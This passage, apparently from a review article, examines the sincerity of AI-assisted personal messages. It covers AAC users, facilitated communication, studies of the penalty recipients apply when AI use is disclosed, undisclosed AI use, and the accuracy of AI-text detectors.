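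The objection is that finding the words is part of apologizing or giving thanks. Someone who has to write "I'm sorry I missed your dinner" must first decide whether they forgot or chose to stay at work. They also have to consider what the evening was like for the friend who was waiting, and what they are willing to do now. They may not feel very sorry until they have done this. If a chatbot writes the apology, the sender can skip that thinking and still send something that reads as if they had done it.

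One user in the collection couldn't tell whether they were angry or just hurt until they typed it out to ChatGPT, which replied with a question. This supports the idea that people learn what they feel by looking for words. It also shows that AI can help people find those words if it asks a question and leaves the drafting to them.

An apology is also an act, and on this view saying it is part of doing it. The worry is older than computers. The University of Kent's *Using AI for love letters can backfire, new study finds* notes that a character in George Bernard Shaw's *Candida*, published in 1898, jokes about a machine that produces love letters and wonders whether the letters would mean anything.

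But people have long used other people's words sincerely. Couples have said "to have and to hold," from the Book of Common Prayer, at their weddings since 1549, and mourners recite psalms. Listeners still believe they mean it. On this view, a message is sincere if the sender endorses it, which means understanding it, agreeing with it and being willing to be held to it. Sam's line about Leo meets that standard. It may even express his affection better than anything he could have written, which is also why people quote poems.

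The history shows that a person can be sincere without composing the words. But a traditional vow is easier to endorse than an AI draft. The couple know the words well in advance, and both know that neither wrote them. The vow also makes a general promise, while a drafted apology typically describes what the sender did and felt. A sender can approve that description in seconds without checking whether it is true, and the experiments on unchecked drafts suggest that many would.

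Endorsement may therefore be enough, but pressing "send" doesn't prove that the sender endorsed the message. A better sign is whether the sender can explain it when the recipient asks. If Leo wants to know which moments Sam had in mind, Sam can tell him about the night drive. A husband who sends "I see how my distance left you feeling alone" but can't name a time when he was distant has endorsed little of it.

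Part of this disagreement is about facts, since reading and approving a draft might lead people to reflect as much as writing one does. A small study by Yang, Yessenbayev and colleagues (2026), *Rewriting the Self*, bears on this indirectly. It had 28 people, nearly all graduate students, write about a stressful experience, and GPT-4o then rewrote each account in more constructive terms. Most participants felt less negative after reading the new version, but it felt less authentic and less their own. Compared with the original account, it was closer to the person they wanted to be but further from the person they were.

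So words that people don't feel they own can still affect them. The study had no group that rewrote their own accounts, so it can't show whether doing so would have affected them more. The finding about aspirations may matter more for some messages than others. Wedding vows are largely promises about the kind of spouse someone intends to be, so it is reasonable for them to describe a better person than the speaker is. But an apology that describes the remorse the sender would like to feel misleads the recipient.

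### When assistance gives people a voice

For some people, the alternative to an assisted message is a much shorter one, a late one or none. Many people who cannot speak, or whose speech is hard to understand, use *augmentative and alternative communication* (AAC), which includes devices that speak or display what the user types. *I, Robot?* (Weinberg, Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues, 2026) reports that they typically compose 12 to 18 words a minute, compared with 125 to 185 for speech. At 15 words a minute, a 30-word reply takes two minutes, while someone speaking at 150 words a minute needs 12 seconds. The conversation has usually moved on before an AAC user can finish typing a joke.

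AI suggestions can save much of that time, but suggestions from a general model often miss the user's tone, and fixing them takes the typing the user was trying to avoid. In the rule for checking drafts, the effort *E* is far higher for these users, so it can be reasonable for them to accept a slightly wrong sentence, even though a day of such sentences may make them sound like someone else.

Weinberg and colleagues cite an earlier study of theirs in which some AAC users were willing to give up some authorship when they had to answer quickly, while others worried about authenticity and about how AI might change the way they saw themselves. They also cite a 2023 study by Valencia and colleagues, in which AAC users feared that others would think them lazy or inauthentic for relying on AI-generated replies.

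A model trained on the user's own conversations should need less correction. Tobias Weinberg, who has used AAC full-time for over a decade, tried this on himself. He usually types in large letters on his phone and shows people the screen. He recorded everything he said this way for seven months, and the team trained a language model on that text. He then spent three months communicating mainly through an app that offered the model's suggestions.

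The model picked up Weinberg's multicultural way of talking, and the team concluded that personalization can make communication more fluent. But he avoided swearing and certain jokes while recording, and later removed expressions he didn't want the model to produce on its own. The remaining material represented only the "good" part of his identity, without much of the slang and dark humour. The model also sometimes suggested intimate details of his life in the wrong company.

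This is one person's experience, and Weinberg helped design the system. He can also read every suggestion and type his own words when none fits. The team limits its conclusions to literate users without cognitive impairments.

People with dyslexia and people writing in a second language have a similar case for using AI. Even Pursuit's *Don’t let AI give your eulogy*, an essay that urges people to write their own tributes, says AI "can be a lifeline" for these groups. In the ABC News story, both Olivia Tai, the artist with the confession box, and the researcher Scott Claessens make exceptions for people with learning disabilities and for couples who don't share a native language.

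Opinions about how AI affects a sender's sense of authorship and voice are more common than measurements. In *LaMPost*, Goodman and colleagues (2022) tested an AI email tool with 19 adults with dyslexia. Participants particularly liked its features for rewriting passages and suggesting subject lines, and knowing that AI was involved didn't reduce their sense of autonomy or self-expression. But the researchers concluded that the language models of the time might not be accurate enough for writers with dyslexia.

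Accuracy is especially important here because the people who need the most help with wording may find it hardest to check. A sender with basic English may know exactly how sad they are about a friend's loss and still be unable to tell whether "I am devastated" is too strong. The tool may also erase features of their writing that they would have liked to keep, as when AI suggestions made Indian writers' emails harder to tell from American ones. A sender can partly address these problems by writing in their first language and having the AI's draft translated back into it before sending.

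### The lesson of facilitated communication

A person who helps someone else communicate may end up speaking for them. In *facilitated communication*, a helper supports the hand or arm of a person with autism or another disability while that person points to letters. Rosemary Crossley developed the method in Australia in the 1970s, and Douglas Biklen brought it to the United States around 1990. People whom doctors had thought incapable of language appeared to type fluent sentences and even poetry, and their families were overjoyed. But some of the messages accused relatives of sexual abuse, and courts then needed to know who had written them.

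Researchers checked who was writing by giving the helper and the disabled person different information. In *An Experimental Assessment of Facilitated Communication*, Wheeler, Jacobson and colleagues (1993) tested 12 people with autism and nine helpers. Each member of a pair looked at a picture the other couldn't see, and the disabled person was asked to type what was in theirs with the helper's support. The pictures were sometimes the same and sometimes different. When they differed, the typed answers never correctly named the disabled person's picture, but they often named the helper's.

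Other controlled tests gave similar results, and in 1994 the American Psychological Association declared that the method had no demonstrated scientific support. Most of the helpers sincerely believed that the words came from the person beside them, but they were guiding that person's hand without realising it, much as people do with a Ouija board. They credited someone else with their own ideas, the opposite mistake to that of people in the memory experiment, who credited themselves with a chatbot's. In both cases, people's confident sense of who the author was proved unreliable.

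Weinberg's typing is very different from this, because nobody touches his hand and he can write without the model. The comparison is more relevant when a system writes whole sentences based on the surrounding conversation and the user contributes only a keyword, a tap or a glance. It is then hard to tell from a fluent, plausible reply what the user wanted to say.

A similar test could show whether a message's content comes from the user or the AI system. The user would watch a short film that the system has no information about, such as one in which a dog steals a sandwich, and then describe it through the system to someone who hasn't seen it. If the message mentions the dog and the sandwich, that content came from the user. In other trials, the researchers would give the system false context, such as a note that the film showed a picnic in the rain. If the user's messages then describe rain,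 that content came from the system. The email study with briefings used a similar method.

The test needs enough trials to rule out luck. If only one of four suggestions is right, a user choosing at random will pick it a quarter of the time, and will get six or more out of ten right only about 2% of the time. The user also needs an easy way to reject all four, or the researchers could mistake a forced choice for agreement.

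Facts are easier to test than tone. A user could get the dog and the sandwich across every time and still sound like a stranger. Researchers could test tone by mixing suggestions from the user's own model with suggestions that say the same thing in another person's style, and seeing which the user picks. For someone like Weinberg, they could also compare the choices with years of messages he typed himself. Someone who has never communicated independently has no such record, so for them the factual test matters most. Failing it would show that the system wasn't conveying what they meant, and shouldn't be taken as evidence that they had nothing to say.

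## How recipients judge a sender known to have used AI

People usually think less of a sender when they learn that AI helped with the message, an effect called the *disclosure penalty*. It tends to be largest for apologies, thanks and other messages meant to show that the sender cares, and it almost disappears when the AI only tidied up the sender's own text.

### Why effort counts as evidence

Signalling theory explains how an action can be convincing because it takes time or effort. The economist Michael Spence used it in 1973 to explain why employers value degrees in subjects the job doesn't require. Finishing a degree is easier for able people, so having one is evidence of ability. Biologists apply the same idea to gazelles that leap high into the air when wild dogs approach. A slow gazelle can't spare the time to leap, and the dogs tend to chase those that leap less.

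Suppose a sender has forgotten a friend's birthday dinner, and a good apology takes 30 minutes to write. A sender who cares about the friendship would spend up to an hour to mend it, while an indifferent one would spend up to ten minutes. If *k* is the cost of the apology and *b* is what mending the friendship is worth to each kind of sender, the apology tells them apart when

$$b_{\text{indifferent}} < k < b_{\text{caring}}$$

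If an apology takes 30 minutes to write, only the caring sender writes one, so the friend can infer that the sender cares. The same is true if a chatbot halves the time to 15 minutes. If it cuts the time to two minutes, both kinds of sender will apologise, and the friend learns nothing from receiving an apology, however eloquent. The caring sender is also worse off, because someone who spends half an hour reworking a chatbot's draft may send a message that looks no different from the two-minute version.

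*Undermining Mental Proof* (Wojtowicz and DeDeo, 2024) treats costly signals as one kind of "mental proof", an observable action that certifies something unobservable about a person's mind. The other kind, the *proof of knowledge*, comes from cryptography. One person convinces another that they know something by doing something they could hardly do without knowing it. In a good protocol, people who have the knowledge always succeed and people who lack it almost never do.

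The effort behind a sincere apology shows that the sender values the friendship, and an accurate account of the harm shows that they understand what they did. Wojtowicz and DeDeo argue that an apology needs both, because a heartfelt apology for the wrong thing fails, and so does an accurate one that seems dashed off.

AI undermines the first part more than the second. A chatbot can describe how people generally feel when a friend forgets their birthday, but it can't mention that this friend kept a seat free all evening unless the sender remembers and types it in. An AI-written apology full of such details should therefore still count for something.

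Effort was never perfect evidence of caring. Some people write movingly with little trouble, while others, such as those who type on a speech device, work hard for every sentence. Wojtowicz and DeDeo accept that signalling can put some people at a disadvantage, and that losing a signal may sometimes leave people better off. Their argument is theoretical, so they predict a penalty but don't estimate its size.

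### AI labels on apologies and on blame

A reader who thinks less of someone for an AI-assisted apology might take the use of AI as a sign that the sender is cold, or might think the apology reveals less about the sender than an unassisted one would. Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues (2025) separated these explanations in *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* by also testing unfriendly messages. An AI-assisted message of blame should make its sender look colder than an unassisted one would if using AI itself seems cold, but less cold if AI makes messages less revealing.

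Participants imagined belonging to a community group with a friend called John. In the scenario, one of the two had helped the other plan a neighbourhood fair, and people at a meeting had harshly criticised the plan. Participants then read a short text from John that either apologised or blamed the participant. Half also saw the line "parts of this message were written with the help of AI". ChatGPT had written every message, and the wording was the same with and without that line.

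In the first experiment, 119 people rated how likely a warm person, and then a cold person, would be to communicate as John did. From the two ratings, *r*, the researchers calculated a score for each message:

$$v = \frac{r_{\text{warm}}}{r_{\text{warm}} + r_{\text{cold}}}$$

A score near 1 indicates a warm sender, a score near 0 indicates a cold one, and 0.5 means the message doesn't help to tell them apart. The apology averaged 0.75 without a label and 0.50 with one, so on average readers treated the AI-assisted apology as no evidence about John's warmth. The blame averaged 0.39 without a label and 0.50 with one, but this change was not statistically significant on its own.

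The second experiment was preregistered and had 280 participants. It added messages in which John thanked the reader or bragged after the fair plan won praise. Participants rated John's warmth from 1 to 7.

| Message from John | Warmth without a label | Warmth with an AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Thanks | 5.59 | 4.76 |
| Apology | 5.83 | 4.75 |
| Brag | 4.08 | 4.31 |
| Blame | 4.08 | 4.22 |

The drops for thanks and apologies are large, at roughly 0.9 and 1.3 standard deviations. The small rises for brags and blame could easily be chance. This pattern is good evidence against the first explanation, because people who saw AI use as cold should have marked John down for all four messages.

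The experiment gives weaker evidence for the idea that labels soften unfriendly messages. If they did, John should have seemed warmer when his bragging and blaming messages were labelled, but the experiment didn't detect this. One reason may be that he scored near the middle of the scale even without a label, so a label had little coldness to remove. A crueller message would be a better test.

John's perceived competence fell overall, from 4.70 to 4.09, with no significant difference between types of message. When the researchers asked why John had used AI, participants mostly assumed he needed help. Many apparently believed that he was sorry but bad at saying so. Of the 145 reasons they gave, 73 were about finding the right words, 30 about a sensitive topic and 22 about lack of time. Only 11 were about laziness and 9 about a lack of regard for the reader.

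In a study discussed by Khadpe and colleagues, Hohenstein and Jung (2020) found that people held a sender less responsible for a conversation that went badly if they knew AI was involved. That may help someone sending a complaint, but it is awkward for someone apologising, whose aim is to accept responsibility.

### Help with apologies, birthdays and wedding vows

Glikson and Asscher (2023), in *AI-mediated apology in a multilingual work context*, tested forgiveness more directly. In three studies, participants read about a conflict between colleagues and an apology that one of them had used AI tools to communicate. Participants found the apology less genuine than one made without such tools and were less willing to forgive. Admitting to the AI use didn't help. But participants didn't judge the apology more harshly when the person had used only one of the three available tools. Glikson and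 Asscher suggest that light use leaves the final wording closer to what the person meant. This is somewhat encouraging for people who apologise in a second language, but less so for those who need a lot of help.

Friends seem to care about effort as well. In *Artificial intelligence and perceived effort in relationship maintenance* (2023), 208 people imagined that a close friend had supported them, given them advice or celebrated their birthday. The friend did this alone, with AI, or with help from another person. Participants thought a friend who used AI had put in less effort than one who acted alone, and they felt less satisfied with that friendship and less certain about it.

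Help from AI did not differ significantly from help from another person on any of these measures. This fits the finding that people feel as guilty about having a friend secretly write a heartfelt message as about having AI do it. Recipients may object mainly to the outsourcing, whether to a person or to AI. However, the experiment had only about 70 people for each kind of help, so it could have missed a modest extra penalty for AI.

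People judge others more harshly for using AI for social tasks than for tasks such as writing computer code, according to Claessens, Veitch and Everett (2025), in *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence*. In six preregistered studies, 3,935 British participants judged people who used AI for tasks ranging from code and daily schedules to love letters, apologies and wedding vows. People who used AI for the social tasks seemed less caring, less authentic, less trustworthy and lazier. The difference between tasks suggests that effort isn't all that matters. Claessens and colleagues conclude that skipping the effort matters largely because it suggests that the person cares less about the task.

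The penalty remained when the person finished the work themselves, had good reasons for using AI and was open about it. This seems to conflict with the apology studies, in which limited use drew no penalty. The order of work may explain the difference. Someone who writes an apology and has software correct it has already done the thinking, whereas someone who finishes a chatbot's draft may not have. Most people in the style-editing experiment said they would prefer to start from an AI draft, so recipients probably penalise the approach that senders like best.

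Readers' judgments also depend on how much the AI helped. Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*, had 261 Japanese readers rate the writers of various texts. The researchers then highlighted sentences as AI-generated or AI-edited, and readers rated the writers again. The highlighted share ranged from none of the text to all of it, although AI had written every text in full.

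Readers' opinions fell further as the highlighted share grew. The fall was steeper for personal messages, such as a thank-you letter or a note to a friend in hospital, than for informational texts such as an encyclopedia entry. On the seven-point scales for caring and likability, the extra drop was about half a point. Readers who considered themselves skilled with AI were more forgiving.

Many readers accepted a small share of AI text as ordinary assistance, but not always in an apology. One reader who learned that AI had supplied 10% of an apology letter wrote that they "can't help but question whether it's truly sincere". Readers rated each author before and after seeing the AI label, so they could guess that the researchers expected a change, which may have exaggerated the effect.

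### Congratulations from a manager

Peter Cardon and Anthony Coman surveyed 1,158 US professionals about an email congratulating a team on reaching its goals. Each person saw one of eight scenarios, which differed in how much AI had helped and whether the email came from their supervisor or from themselves.

University of Florida's *Is writing with AI at work undermining your credibility?* reports that 83% of participants considered the supervisor sincere when AI helped lightly with the message, compared with 40% to 52% when it helped heavily. The share who found the message professional fell from 95% to around 70%. Dolan (2025) reports in *Managers who use AI to write emails seen as less sincere* that 93% agreed that the supervisor was the author of the lightly assisted email, but only 25% agreed when AI had done most of the writing and the supervisor's prompt was not shown.

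Respondents didn't think the heavily assisted emails were less effective, and most said they were comfortable with a supervisor using AI for such a message. So a person could approve of the practice and think the email was effective, but still doubt that the supervisor meant it.

Employees judged themselves more leniently, rating their own AI use about the same at every level. In USC Marshall's *AI-Assisted Emails May Put Trustworthiness at Risk in Workplace Communications*, Cardon explains that employees assume they read through their own drafts and make them sound like their own writing, but imagine that a manager didn't take the time. The experiments on unchecked drafts suggest that many employees overestimate how carefully they check their own.

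An earlier study by the same researchers tested an apology and a correction as well as congratulations, using drafts from ChatGPT and Google's writing tool. The University of Florida's *Should you use AI to write work emails* reports that professionals rated every message positively when they didn't know AI had written it. Once they knew, they found all the ChatGPT messages and one of the Google messages less sincere and caring.

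Recipients may judge a sender more harshly when the sender is a manager. Some respondents felt that writing a short email to the team was part of a supervisor's job, and that someone who couldn't do it shouldn't be in charge. People don't hold friends to that standard, so the doubts about competence probably apply less to friendships than the doubts about sincerity do.

### Why some studies found a smaller penalty or none

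An influential early experiment appears to contradict the finding that personal messages suffer most. *Will AI Console Me when I Lose my Pet?* (Liu, Mittal and colleagues, 2022) showed 147 people 12 emails, all written by the researchers. A third of participants were told that the sender had written the emails, a third that the sender had used a smart auto-complete system, and a third that an advanced AI had written them on the sender's behalf. The average trust scores, on a five-point scale, were as follows.

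| Type of email | Sender alone | Sender with auto-complete | AI on sender's behalf | Drop from first to last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product inquiry | 3.40 | 3.21 | 3.12 | 0.28 |
| Party invitation | 3.93 | 3.81 | 3.71 | 0.22 |
| Condolences for a lost pet | 4.59 | 4.42 | 4.18 | 0.41 |

Liu and colleagues emphasise that people trusted the more personal emails more, even when they thought AI had written them. The researchers had expected the opposite. But the trust questions differed between the types of email. Participants were asked, for example, whether the customer in the product inquiry would buy the product, and whether the sender of the condolences really understood the friend's loss. So a higher score for the condolences doesn't show that people trusted that sender more.

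Comparing the columns avoids this problem, because the questions are the same across each row. In that comparison, using AI hurt the sender most in the condolences, which is consistent with later studies. The interviews support this reading, since all ten interviewees thought it inappropriate to have AI write highly personal emails.

Diamond found that AI labels had no significant effect on how people rated text messages. The study had 26 participants, mostly science and engineering students, who read 18 short texts. A third of the texts were labelled as AI-assisted, a third were labelled as unassisted, and a third had no label. Participants rated the texts from 0 to 10 on tone, clarity and how well the writer had conveyed their intent. Texts labelled as AI-assisted scored lower than those labelled as unassisted on all three, but by only 0.06, 0.33 and 0.29 points respectively.

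The sample was so small that the results can't rule out a drop of up to about 0.8 points in how well the writer conveyed their intent. The choice of questions probably matters more, because Diamond asked about the message and not the sender. The managers' emails show how much judgments of the two can differ, since heavy AI use made the supervisor seem less sincere but didn't make the email less effective. Many of Diamond's texts were also requests for advice or chat about television, which gave readers little to doubt.

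The same distinction helps explain another conflicting result. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) calls the effect of disclosure unsettled, partly because Li and Yang (2024) found that AI labels didn't change how accurate or credible people found online content. Li and Yang also measured opinions of content. But *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) describes 13 preregistered experiments with over 3,000 participants in which disclosing AI use reduced trust, whether or not people already suspected it.

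The wording of the labels explains less. John's messages carried a mild label that mentioned only "help", much like Diamond's, yet opinions of John fell sharply. How much attention people pay to a label may matter more. Participants in the experiments with John read a single message and then judged its sender. Those in the email study read 12 messages with the same notice above each, and one interviewee admitted forgetting about the AI while reading.

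Diamond's sample may also have contributed, because students who use AI a lot may mind it less, as the more skilled Japanese readers did. However, Liu and colleagues found no significant link between people's attitudes to AI and their trust in the sender. Several teams reported large penalties in 2025, so Diamond's suggestion that AI has become too common to bother people is unlikely.

### Two cases from 2023

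In February 2023, a gunman killed three students at Michigan State University. An office at Vanderbilt University's Peabody College responded by emailing the college's students a message about caring for one another. The email ended with a note that the text was a paraphrase from ChatGPT. Students were outraged, an associate dean apologised for poor judgment, and two administrators temporarily stepped back from their roles in the office.

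The office was honest about using AI, but that didn't protect it from criticism, much as admitting AI use didn't help the colleagues in the apology studies. The reaction is striking because official condolences are often generic, and readers rarely assume that a dean wrote every word alone. But the email could do little for students except show that someone at the college had thought about them, and the AI disclosure in its last line gave them reason to doubt that.

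The other case involved Koko, an online service where people give each other emotional support. In January 2023 its co-founder Rob Morris described a trial in which helpers could have GPT-3 draft replies for them to edit or send. About 4,000 people received support this way. Morris said that recipients rated the AI-assisted messages higher than messages written by people alone, and that response times halved. Koko still withdrew the feature. Morris wrote that the messages stopped working once people learned a machine had helped, because "simulated empathy feels weird, empty".

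Wojtowicz and DeDeo use a similar example, a crisis hotline. Callers are comforted partly because a stranger listened and took the trouble to answer. A caller who suspects that the volunteer pasted their words into a chatbot may lose that comfort even if the advice is good.

Morris described the trial in social media posts, not a controlled study, so there are no published figures for how much ratings fell when people learned about the AI. Critics also accused Koko of experimenting on people in distress without proper consent. Some of the bad feeling in both cases may therefore have been anger at an institution, which a friend's text message wouldn't provoke.

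### From John to a real friend

Nearly all the measured penalties come from vignettes, in which people read about an imaginary sender and say how they would feel. Researchers use vignettes because they can keep the message identical and change only the label saying whether AI was used. But no participant had actually been stood up or risked losing a friend. Khadpe and colleagues note that their experiments can't show whether people would behave differently towards a sender like the one described. A one-point drop in rated warmth might lead to a cooler reply, or it might soon be forgotten.

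The penalty could be smaller in a close relationship. Participants knew only that their bond with John had "grown strong over time", so one text had a big influence on their opinion of him. A real friend has years of other evidence, and may know that the sender is dyslexic or drove across town last month to help with a move. Wojtowicz and DeDeo's theory is consistent with this, since it holds that mental proofs matter most when people have no other grounds for trust.

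The penalty for using AI could also be larger in close relationships. An apology comes when trust is already damaged, and then even old friends look for proof. People also keep and reread messages from those they love. One person interviewed by Liu and colleagues imagined taking a sentence of condolence to heart and later learning that AI had supplied it, a kind of disappointment that vignettes about a stranger's email can't measure.

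Real recipients can also ask the sender what they meant. Participants in the vignettes saw one message and had no way to reply, so they couldn't find out whether John was sincere.

People don't usually label personal messages to show whether they used AI. A sender can admit to using it, keep quiet, or keep quiet and be found out, and most of these experiments compare admitting it only with a message that gives no hint of AI. *Study reveals a double standard in how we view AI-assisted communication* (Setionago, 2026) reports that people viewed open use more favourably than secret use when they compared the two directly. But *People remain "blissfully ignorant" of AI use in everyday messages* (Dolan, 2026) reports that recipients who are told nothing generally assume a person wrote the message. A sender who keeps quiet therefore avoids the penalty unless someone finds out, which gives people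 who value honesty a reason to hide their use of AI.

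## Misplaced trust when AI use is not disclosed

Recipients who assume a person wrote every message will trust some senders too much, but those who start looking for AI may blame honest senders.

### Four versions of the same email

For *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, Zhu and Molnar (2025) asked 647 US adults in November 2024 to imagine getting an email from Alex. Alex was a close friend saying thank you, an applicant for a nanny job, an applicant for a data analyst job, or a colleague giving feedback on a project. ChatGPT had written all the emails, which averaged 232 words, but the study's instructions didn't mention AI.

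After participants read the email, the researchers told one group that Alex had written it alone and another that Alex had generated it entirely with a chatbot, without edits. They told a third group that it could be either and told the fourth nothing about AI, as is usual with real email. Everyone then rated Alex on ten traits, such as sincerity, diligence and intelligence. The researchers put the ratings on a common scale, where zero is the average across all participants, and combined them into one score.

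| What participants knew about the email | Average impression of Alex |
|---|---|
| Alex wrote it alone | 0.39 |
| Nothing | 0.43 |
| It could be either | 0.13 |
| A chatbot wrote all of it | −0.94 |

The difference between the first two rows could easily be due to chance. If the uninformed group had been at all suspicious, its score should have fallen from 0.39 towards −0.94. The largest drop within the 95% confidence interval is 0.08, about 6% of the distance between those scores.

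People who were told that Alex might have used AI rated Alex lower, although they had learned no new facts about Alex. Zhu and Molnar infer that people don't normally consider that someone may have used AI, and that they become somewhat more critical once the possibility is mentioned.

Seven months later the researchers ran a second experiment with 654 people and more varied messages, which Dolan lists as a social media post about an internship, texts apologising for a cancelled dinner, and an online dating profile. The pattern was the same. Uninformed participants also credited the sender with as much mental effort as they did a known human writer. Participants who knew about the AI thought the sender had made less effort and that the text reflected the sender's feelings less accurately, and these two beliefs fully accounted for the penalty.

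People's own use of AI made little difference to how they judged messages. Molnar reports in The Conversation that people who used AI at least every other day were slightly more forgiving when they knew a message was AI-generated. But when they knew nothing about its origin, they were no more sceptical than people who never used AI.

Recipients who assume a person wrote an AI message overestimate the effort behind it, but they may still judge the sender's feelings correctly. If Sam used AI to write his wedding toast for Leo, a friend who believes he spent a week on it overestimates his work, but not necessarily his affection for Leo.

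### How suspicious a recipient should be

Zhu and Molnar use a simple formula for what a recipient who isn't sure should think of the sender:

$$I_U = p_H I_H + p_{AI} I_{AI}$$

Here *I*<sub>H</sub> is the impression of someone known to have written the message alone, and *I*<sub>AI</sub> is the impression of someone known to have generated it with AI. The recipient weights each by its probability. A recipient who thinks there is a 20% chance that Alex used AI should therefore rate Alex at 0.8 × 0.39 + 0.2 × (−0.94), or about 0.12.

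That is almost exactly what the "could be either" group gave. Rearranging the formula shows the chance of AI that their ratings imply:

$$p_{AI} = \frac{I_U - I_H}{I_{AI} - I_H} = \frac{0.13 - 0.39}{-0.94 - 0.39} \approx 0.195$$

The paper itself reports 19.4%, presumably because it used unrounded averages. So even after being reminded about chatbots, people judged Alex as if the email were about four times as likely to be written by a person as by AI.

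People may not average the two impressions in the way this calculation assumes. Zhu and Molnar point out that wrongly accusing a friend could seem worse than being fooled, so someone who strongly suspects that a friend used AI might still give them the benefit of the doubt. People may also prefer to think well of those they know. On average, participants guessed that 42% of Americans had ever used a chatbot to write or edit a message to someone, but only 34% of their own friends, relatives and close colleagues had.

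The 19.4% is not directly comparable with the paper's finding that 46% of participants had used a chatbot to write or edit a message to someone in the previous two weeks. Zhu and Molnar call the lack of suspicion "especially striking" in view of the 46%, but that figure is a share of people, and a recipient needs to know what share of messages involved a chatbot. Someone who had help with one email and typed 200 texts alone still counts towards the 46%.

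The paper also reports that people used AI for messages on an average of 2.25 days out of 14, or 16% of days, which allows a rough estimate of the share of messages involving AI. If people sent about the same number of messages every day and used AI for all of them on those days, the share would be 16%. If they used it for one message in ten on those days, the share would be 1.6%. The formula then gives a calibrated impression of 0.18 in the first case and 0.37 in the second. Both figures are a little too low, because many of the messages would only have been edited with AI and would draw a smaller penalty than wholly generated ones.

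A recipient who assumes that a friend typed a two-line text is therefore probably right. The same assumption is riskier for the kind of message in the first experiment. People are more likely to seek help with a 232-word letter of thanks or a job application than with a text saying they're running late, so the share of AI text among such messages could be far above 16%. Use may also have grown since 2024. Recipients don't seem to be in the habit of adjusting their guess about AI use to the kind of message they receive.

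### Looking for signs of AI

Closer reading helps people detect AI-generated text less than they expect. In *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2023) ran six experiments in which 4,600 people tried to tell AI-generated self-descriptions from human ones in profiles for job, home-rental and dating sites. Participants did hardly better than chance, as Copper Sun's *What the research says about trust in AI content* (2026) recounts. They took words such as "I" and "my", mentions of family, and colloquial language as signs of a human author, but these were at least as common in the AI-generated profiles.

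The cues fail because language models learn from text that people wrote. People often mention their children when describing themselves, so a model asked for a self-description will mention children too. The researchers also showed that someone who knows which cues readers rely on can select AI text that readers judge to be human more often than real human text.

These experiments used older models, but text from newer ones is no easier for ordinary readers to spot. dpa's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (August 2026) reported similar trouble with fiction. Practice seems to help. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) asked five people who often used chatbots for writing to judge whether 300 articles were AI-generated, and their majority verdict was wrong about only one. Yet the heavy users in Zhu and Molnar's experiments were no more suspicious than anyone else.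 The ability to spot AI text is of little use to people who don't think to look for it, and a text message contains far fewer clues than an article.

Software can do much better than untrained readers at detecting AI text. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) tested four detectors on a large collection of human and AI text. The best, the commercial product Pangram, almost never mistook human text for AI text or the reverse. It remained largely accurate on passages of under 50 words and on AI text that another program had disguised, whereas the other detectors' results varied from case to case. Only Pangram could reliably catch AI text while wrongly flagging no more than one in 200 human-written texts.

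Even a low false-alarm rate matters when most messages are honest. Suppose someone checks 1,000 messages, 50 of which came from a chatbot. A detector that catches all 50 and wrongly flags one in 200 of the others will flag about five honest messages, so about one in 11 of its flags will be false. If it wrongly flags one in 20, it will flag about 48 honest messages, and nearly half of its flags will be false.

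Many personal messages mix AI and human writing, such as a chatbot's draft to which the sender has added an opening and a family joke. Zhu and Molnar note that such mixed text is especially hard to detect. Even a perfect detector couldn't show whether the sender had thought about the message and meant it. Running a friend's apology through a detector would also signal considerable distrust, which might do more harm than the AI did.

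### When a person speaks the program's words

In *Most People Don't Realize When a Personal Message They Receive Was Written*, an article republished by Katie Couric Media, Molnar advises people who want to seem heartfelt to phone, leave a voicemail or speak in person. Speech is harder to delegate than text, but older experiments show that a human voice and face can also make a machine's words more credible.

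In *A truly human interface*, Kevin Corti and Alex Gillespie (2015) use the term "echoborg" for a person who hears a chatbot's replies and immediately repeats them aloud, so that someone else can talk to the program face to face. In three studies, they compared echoborgs with the same kind of program on a screen.

In the first study, participants knew they might be dealing with a machine and tried to find out. Having a person speak the chatbot's words (an "echoborg") didn't improve the chatbot's chance of passing as a person, although participants rated it as more humanlike. In the second, participants had to decide whether the other party was producing a chatbot's words or was a person pretending to be a chatbot. Those who met an echoborg were more likely to think a person was pretending. In the third, participants weren't warned that a program might be involved. The vast majority of those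 who talked to an echoborg didn't sense anything robotic, unlike those who used a screen.

The chatbots of 2015 were crude, so the speaker's presence must have accounted for much of the result in the third study. The contrast with the first study also fits Zhu and Molnar's explanation, since people who were warned looked for a machine, while those who weren't made the ordinary assumption that people choose their own words. Someone reading a chatbot's apology to a friend over the phone would exploit the same assumption. This would be harder to keep up if the friend asked questions, unless a chatbot was listening in and suggesting answers.

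### Honest writers under suspicion

Recipients can also wrongly blame an honest writer for using AI. Jakesch, French and colleagues (2019), in *AI-Mediated Communication*, studied this with Airbnb host profiles. Readers who believed that AI had written all the profiles trusted the hosts about as much as readers who believed that people had written them all. But readers who believed the set was mixed distrusted the hosts whose profiles they thought were AI-written. The researchers named this the "Replicant Effect", after the androids in *Blade Runner*.

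When only some hosts use AI to write their profiles, readers have a reason to compare them, and may wonder what those who use it are hiding or why they didn't bother to write their own. If every host used the same tool, its use would reveal nothing about a particular host. Personal messages are now mixed in this way, with some written using AI and others without it. Hosts who wrote their own profiles also risk being distrusted if readers associate their style with machines, because readers have only weak cues to go on. Similarly, when the pairs of strangers chatted with smart replies, their guesses about who had used them were only loosely related to the truth.

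This seems to contradict Zhu and Molnar's experiments, where participants were trusting, but the Airbnb study prompted people to think about AI by telling them about it. In some settings, people think about AI without a researcher prompting them. Molnar told Dolan that vigilance at universities can "slide into full-on paranoia", and pointed to lawsuits over students whom colleges had failed or expelled on suspicion of using AI. He and Zhu are now testing whether high stakes or a bad personal experience makes people suspicious elsewhere.

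Two sources suggest wider unease. De Vos (2026) writes in *The rise of AI suspicion* that judgments about AI now shape how people encounter news, social media, art and books. Hale (2026) reports in *Study finds people are starting to fear sounding like AI* that professional content creators worry about sounding like AI. Both concern writing for an audience, and readers have less reason to give its author the benefit of the doubt than they would a friend.

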